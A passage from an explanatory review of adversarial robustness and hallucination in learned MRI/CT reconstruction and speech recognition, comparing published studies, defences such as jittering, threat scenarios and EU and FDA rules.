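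Some false details were present in the altered measurements. When Genzel and colleagues ran total variation on the measurements they had altered to attack ItNet on the ellipse data, the reconstruction contained the same false ellipses. Perturbations computed to attack total variation did not work on the networks.

### A second comparison

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared four methods on ten fastMRI knee images, using a quarter of the usual measurements. Two were trained networks, a U-Net and the more advanced E2E-VarNet. The third was a classical method that represents the image with a sparse set of wavelets. The fourth, ConvDecoder, was an untrained network. It starts with random parameters and adjusts them until its output fits one patient's measurements, so it uses the network's structure but no data from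 other scans.

Darestani and colleagues attacked four methods separately and then applied every perturbation to all four. Each method's error rose substantially under the perturbations computed for it. Perturbations computed for U-Net had only a mild effect on the wavelet method, and vice versa. An experiment that computes perturbations only for networks will therefore make classical methods look stable.

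In the error curves from Darestani and colleagues, ConvDecoder does slightly better than U-Net and the wavelet method, and E2E-VarNet does slightly worse. But they warn against ranking the methods by these curves, because an attack may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another. Ten images are also too few to establish small differences.

They then tested changes that can occur without an attacker, such as using a method prepared for brain scans on knee scans, or using a method prepared for one hospital's knee scans on those from another hospital. Trained and untrained methods lost similar amounts of accuracy. The classical method also lost accuracy because researchers choose its settings using a particular set of images. It recovered less detail than the networks did on small abnormalities in real scans.

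Neither comparison included reconstructors that use a generative model, such as a diffusion model, to describe what images usually look like. Genzel and colleagues expected generative methods to be about as robust as the networks they tested, but their results don't show how stable diffusion-based reconstruction is.

### Why the results disagree

Borrowed attacks explain much of the original disagreement, but not all of it, because some networks really are less stable than others. Buğday and colleagues note that their results contradict those of Genzel and colleagues, and the budgets don't explain the difference. On multi-coil knee scans, Buğday and colleagues' perturbation changed the zero-filled image by about 2%, and UNet's output changed by 23%. With a 2% budget, Genzel and colleagues' UNet had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 8.2% without an attack. By the triangle inequality,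 its output can't have moved by more than about 17.6% on average. (This comparison assumes that both groups divided by the size of the whole image.)

One possible reason, which Genzel and colleagues suspect, is that the networks in the 2020 experiments were trained on noiseless measurements. Researchers using real scans can make the same mistake, because they usually create the network's input by deleting measurements from a complete scan. The remaining measurements match the "true" image exactly, noise included, so the network isn't trained to handle measurement errors.

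Stability also depends on the sampling pattern. Genzel and colleagues mainly used measurements along radial lines through the centre of k-space. When they switched to the parallel lines of the fastMRI challenge, both total variation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the new pattern measured more of k-space (23% compared with 17%). The parallel lines left some vertical features almost unmeasured, so a small perturbation could create or distort them. Darestani and colleagues also used parallel lines, which may be one reason all their methods were vulnerable.

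The studies also differ in where the attacker makes the change. Antun and colleagues mostly searched for a change to the image and then computed its effect on the measurements, while Genzel and colleagues changed the measurements directly. A good reconstructor should show a change to the image, because it represents a real change in the body, but ignore a change to the measurements, because it represents scanner error. The same percentage can also represent changes of different sizes. If a scanner measures 17% of the frequencies, a random change to the image keeps only about 41% of its L2 norm in the measurements, since $\sqrt{0.17} \approx 0.41$.

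The noise level may help reconcile the theory with the experiments. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) argues that networks often can't deliver highly accurate solutions even with very little noise, but can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is large. Hospitals don't need images accurate to six digits, so the high-noise case may be closer to practice.

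### Average error and small details

Like PSNR, the average errors in these comparisons can look acceptable even when a small part of the image is dangerously wrong. With a 2% budget, ItNet's average error on the knee scans rose from 7.1% to 8.6%. If all the extra error were in one place, a patch of about 15 by 15 pixels could be off by the image's typical brightness.

Concentrated errors affect classical methods too. On the ellipses, the attack on total variation produced point-like artefacts. When the budget grew from 5% to 8%, total variation's error rose from 14.2% to 20.7%, but its SSIM stayed at 0.93. At 8%, ItNet had a lower error (19.0%) but also a lower SSIM (0.88), so which method looks more robust depends on the measure. *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI* (Alaifari and colleagues, 2022) focuses on such localised artefacts.

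A more relevant test would attack the part of the image that a doctor needs. Buğday and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Morshuis and colleagues that maximised the error within a chosen region of fastMRI images. It attacked only learned models, U-Net and E2E-VarNet, so it can't show whether a classical method would have done better in the same region.

Networks could also be more dangerous even if they make fewer errors. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, point out that radiologists know the typical faults of classical methods and can allow for them. False anatomy in a sharp image is much harder to spot. In one of their examples, a network that enlarged a low-resolution CT image added two false loops of bowel, which became evident only when the result was compared with an image from the complete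 data. Such errors are a strong reason to test networks with radiologists, but neither Genzel and colleagues nor Darestani and colleagues measured how often a doctor would be misled.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence, called jittering, is to add fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training, which takes almost no extra computation. In one test by Genzel and colleagues, ItNet trained without jittering failed abruptly on a handwritten digit once the attack reached about 15% of the measurements, while the version trained with jittering did not. Jittering also made a UNet for CT clearly more stable under a 1% attack. Genzel and colleagues illustrate each comparison with a single image, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

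Jittering, or adding noise during training, can make a network lose detail. Colbrook and colleagues trained two U-Nets on images of ellipses, one with noise and one without, then added the small text "Can u see it?" to a test image. The network trained without noise reproduced the text but was unstable under attack. The one trained with noise was stable but almost erased the text. A FIRENET kept the text and remained stable. Granstedt and colleagues likewise describe added noise as improving stability but reducing performance. However, Genzel and colleagues' jittered networks still had lower average errors than total variation on clean knee scans, so the loss need not be large. The loss probably depends on how much noise the developer adds and on whether the training images contain similar details.

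Computing perturbations makes adversarial training slower than training with random noise, as it does for segmentation. Adversarial training also can't recover information the scanner never measured. Suppose the training set contains the two-pixel images (5, 5) and (9, 1), and the scanner measures only their sum. Colbrook and colleagues show that the best response under their version of adversarial training is the average, (7, 3), which is wrong for both images.

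Adversarial training can make a network blur its reconstructions even when different images give different measurements. Suppose one image gives a measurement of 10 and another gives 10.1. A network could tell them apart on clean data, but an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.1 can change either measurement to 10.05, where the network has to output a compromise between the two images. Training with a larger budget protects against larger perturbations but forces more of these compromises.

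Developers can also build in steps that make the image fit the measurements. These steps helped ItNet, which had the lowest error under attack in most of Genzel and colleagues' tests. But they don't guarantee stability, since E2E-VarNet has similar steps and its error still rose substantially when Darestani and colleagues attacked it. Checking the finished image against the measurements can catch a network whose output doesn't fit them, but not a false detail that does.

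A developer can add a more stable method after an unstable one. Colbrook and colleagues passed AUTOMAP's distorted image and the altered measurements to a 25-layer FIRENET, which repaired the image. The combination also withstood a new attack computed against both parts together. The stability guarantee depends on the image being sparse and the sampling pattern being suitable.

*Ambiguity in Solving Imaging Inverse Problems with Deep-Learning-Based Operators* studies a related problem, sharpening blurred photographs. It proposes a very small network that is less accurate than a large U-Net but much more stable. It also proposes filtering out high frequencies before the image enters the network. A filter like this can be used without knowing anything about the noise, but in a scan it could remove the fine detail that a doctor is looking for.

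None of these defences protects software that later analyses the image. Genzel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from reconstructed images, then attacked the reconstruction and classification steps together. The classifier failed whether the reconstruction came from a network or from total variation, although a person could still read the digit in every image they published.

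## Where could these attacks cause harm, and what would an attacker need?

These attacks are most practical where the attacker can legitimately supply the input, for example by uploading a picture or sending a scan to an insurer. They are least practical against MRI and CT reconstruction, because an outsider would usually have to break into the hospital's network to reach the raw data, and could then do the same harm in simpler ways. Speech recognisers and scan reconstructors also produce fabricated content without being attacked, which is a separate reason to study how they fail.

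### Seven uses compared

An adversarial example is most useful to an attacker who controls a system's input but not its output, and who expects a person to see or hear that input. An attacker who can change the output directly doesn't need to fool the model. If nobody checks the input, the attacker can submit an obviously false one.

The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| Use | Access needed | Likely consequence | Would a person notice? | Easier attack |
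|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice commands | A loudspeaker near the device, or a video that someone plays there | An unwanted call, purchase or unlocked door | Often, if the device answers aloud and someone is in the room | Speaking the command while the owner is out |
| Clinical dictation | A sound in the consulting room, or the audio file | Wrong or missing words in a patient's record | Gibberish, yes; a missing "not", perhaps not | Editing the record with a stolen password |
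| Captions for blind users | Any image that the user will open | A false description of a product, person or hazard | The user usually can't check the picture | Writing a false description for the image |
| Content moderation | An ordinary upload | Prohibited material stays up, or harmless material comes down | Only if a moderator or another user looks | Coded wording, or a private channel |
| Driving | A poster by the road, or the camera data inside the car | A missed pedestrian or a false obstacle | Perhaps not in time | Covering a sign or dazzling the camera |
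| Surgery | The video feed in the operating theatre | A wrong outline of an organ or blood vessel | The surgeon also sees the tissue and would catch large errors | Disrupting the video or the display |
| MRI and CT reconstruction | Raw scanner data and, in the published attacks, the network itself | A false lesion, or a hidden real one | A radiologist might not, if the anatomy looks plausible | Changing the finished image or the report |

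In speech recognition, the easiest errors to cause are also the easiest to notice. Untargeted attacks work better than targeted ones when played through a loudspeaker in a room, but they mostly produce garbled text, which a doctor who rereads a note would probably catch. Changing "no allergy to penicillin" to "known allergy to penicillin" would be harder to spot, but it requires control over particular words. If a hospital builds its dictation system on a public recogniser, an attacker can develop untargeted attacks on the public model, and such attacks transfer well to fine-tuned versions.

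Blind users are less able to notice a false caption because they often can't compare it with the picture. But someone who controls a web page doesn't need an adversarial image to mislead them, because they can write a false image description for a screen reader to read aloud. An adversarial image is useful mainly where a platform or app generates its own descriptions. Even then, attacks on closed models give little control over the wording.

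Content moderation is an easier target for someone who wants to hide prohibited material, because any harmless caption or transcript will do. The attacker also uploads a digital file, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive a camera or microphone. They can then see whether the upload stays online, though a platform can limit these attempts by blocking accounts after repeated violations. Getting someone else's post removed is harder, because the attacker would have to alter that person's file before it goes online.

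For driving, the strongest results come from perturbations added to digital images. An attacker who can change a car's camera data has already broken into the car's computers and may be able to interfere with it more directly. An attacker who puts up a poster needs no such access, but in street tests the poster's effect was mostly local and weakened with distance. A wrong segmentation map doesn't always lead to a wrong manoeuvre, since a car may combine several sensors and follow objects over many frames.

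The evidence that these attacks could cause harm during surgery is indirect. The medical attacks with the clearest results used photographs of skin and the retina, whereas an attack during an operation would have to keep working on moving video.

An attacker who changes a finished scan can choose the exact shape and position of a false lesion and doesn't need the reconstruction network. Attacks on the raw data haven't shown the same control, but they can evade a safeguard that catches changes to the finished image. If a hospital digitally signs its images after reconstruction, the signature will reveal later edits but not earlier changes to the raw data.

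### Who would have a motive?

Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that fraud is a likely motive in US healthcare. Insurers often demand a particular test result before they pay a claim, and they invest heavily in finding unjustified bills. Some providers already look for combinations of billing codes that raise their payments, a practice called upcoding. Finlayson and colleagues suggest upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on the insurer's payment algorithm.

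Some attackers would not need to breach a hospital. A dishonest clinic already has its patients' images and sends them to the insurer itself. If the insurer uses a model to confirm a diagnosis, the clinic could alter an image so that the model finds disease while a human auditor sees nothing suspicious.

The argument applies better to segmentation than to reconstruction. An altered photograph could make a model outline a larger lesion, and the photograph would still look normal. In an attack on reconstruction, the false detail appears in the finished scan, where an auditor can see it. A clinic that wanted a scan showing that detail could instead submit another patient's, although an auditor might recognise the duplicate.

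### Invented speech without an attacker

Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported text and about 38% of those were potentially harmful. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the study used more than 13,000 clips, and the harmful text included violence, invented associations and false claims of authority. That works out to about 130 transcripts with invented text, about 50 of them potentially harmful.

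The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection for studying aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to speak or understand language. They were not clinical dictation, so the 1% figure can't be applied directly to doctors' notes. Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, which suggests that people who speak haltingly are more at risk than a doctor dictating fluently.

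Sounds without speech cause the problem far more often. Barański and colleagues reported in 2025 that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such inputs. Word error rate can't measure this failure because the formula divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero here. Researchers instead count how often the model writes any text.

Newer systems have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three recent recognisers and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio on recordings of noise, and the four models wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, though its developers also assembled the test set. The fault can spread between models because developers have trained some, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts.

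*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes Whisper's tendency to invent text when there is no speech as a vulnerability to "accidental" adversarial examples. The comparison is useful, but the mechanism is probably different. The invented text often consists of acknowledgements, fillers or phrases typical of subtitles, which suggests that the model defaults to common phrases when the audio contains no speech. A PGD attack instead relies on a precise pattern that random noise would almost never match. The two problems also need different defences. The paper lists the most common invented phrases so that software can find and remove them, but such a list can't catch a sentence that an attacker chose.

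These results therefore don't show that a recogniser vulnerable to attack will also invent more text in ordinary use. Testing that would require measuring both failures on the same models.

### Invented anatomy without an attacker

The link between attacks and ordinary errors is better supported for scans. Granstedt and colleagues write that devices are more likely to hallucinate if a small change in the input substantially changes their output. They call a hallucination impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. A benign hallucination can become impactful if someone later uses the same record for another decision.

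A worst-case test can show that a reconstructor is unstable, but Granstedt and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure whether the resulting errors are plausible. A stable network can also hallucinate, for example by returning the same image of a healthy knee for every patient. Instability is therefore a warning sign, but neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination.

Granstedt and colleagues warn that a method with fewer errors can still do more harm if its errors are plausible and therefore harder to catch. Suppose a conventional method makes ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists catch nine of them. A learned method makes only four, but they look so natural that radiologists catch one. Treatment decisions are then based on three scans with undetected errors instead of one.

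There is some clinical evidence that such errors occur. Granstedt and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bosbach and colleagues in which learned reconstruction of a fast MRI scan falsely showed cartilage separated from the bone (delamination). They also describe software that added false tumours when converting one type of MRI image into another. These cases show that false anatomy can appear without an attacker, but they don't show how often this happens.

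Rare anatomy is a likely cause of false details in reconstructed scans, since even a large training set may contain few or no examples of an unusual condition. Ordinary testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a reconstructor produces a dangerous false detail in one scan out of 100,000. A test on 3,000 scans would have about a 97% chance of missing it, because $(1 - 10^{-5})^{3000} \approx 0.97$. Over a million hospital scans, the software would produce about ten such errors on average.

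A worst-case test can find this kind of failure by searching for it directly, but it can't show whether the failure would occur once in 100,000 scans or never happen in practice. Granstedt and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how well people or programs perform a medical task with the images, such as detecting or measuring a lesion. A sensible approach would use attacks to find a network's weaknesses and then check whether those weaknesses cause errors on real scans from many hospitals.

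Errors can also build up when one model's output becomes another's input. A hospital might reconstruct a scan with one model, outline a tumour with a second and draft the report with a third. Granstedt and colleagues warn that such a chain can be high-risk even if each model seems low-risk alone.

### Protective uses

The same methods can protect people from unwanted transcription. Neural Voice Camouflage and *Whispering Under the Eaves* both use perturbations to make private speech harder for a recogniser to transcribe. Here the speaker uses the attack as a defence against an eavesdropper.

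Protecting speech with a perturbation is harder in some respects than attacking a recogniser with one. A criminal can try many recordings and keep the one that works, but a speaker has to protect every sensitive sentence. The speaker usually doesn't know which recogniser the listener uses, and untargeted attacks don't transfer reliably between different designs. The listener can also keep the recording and try a better recogniser years later, when the speaker can no longer change the perturbation. A person can still understand the recording by ear, because these methods are meant to keep the speech intelligible to humans.

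Tools that use these attacks to protect privacy can also harm other people. A sound that stops a hidden recorder from transcribing a conversation could also disrupt live captions for a deaf person in the same room.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, mentions adversarial examples by name. It requires developers of high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect or respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no perturbation budget, pass mark or standard test, and instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

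Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats attacks and ordinary failures separately. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of changed outputs from natural ones, such as new data that differ from the training data. Paragraph 4 seems to cover text that a speech recogniser invents during a pause. It is less clear which paragraph covers insurance fraud, because a clinic that alters its own images may be an authorised user of the system.

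These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. One reason it gives is that the technical standards were late.

The regulation also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A product can count as high-risk because its AI is a safety component, but the regulation's introductory text excludes AI meant only for user assistance or convenience from that term. Many captioning tools and voice assistants would therefore probably not count as safety components, even if a blind user relies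 on one to avoid a hazard.

US guidance on medical devices is less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, labeled "Not for Implementation". *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists the AI threats that the draft recommends manufacturers of certain "cyber devices" address, including model evasion, another name for attacks with adversarial examples. The FDA's agenda for fiscal year 2026 put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance. A separate final guidance, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers device security more generally and is also nonbinding.

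The January 2025 draft is more useful for ordinary failures. It recommends testing a device on data from sites not used to develop it, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers describe the scanners and reconstruction methods behind their data and consider whether users interpret the output correctly. Testing at other sites could reveal that a reconstructor fails on another hospital's scanner, but three sites may have too few patients to reveal a rare false detail.

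In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the risks listed in the agency's discussion paper include hallucinations that may appear authentic to users. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper sets no requirements and covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output. A diffusion-based reconstructor might fit that description, while an ordinary U-Net probably would not, although both can add false anatomy.

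The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST gives regulators and manufacturers common terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and access, though it creates no legal duties. A safety claim such as "resistant to adversarial examples" means little without those details.
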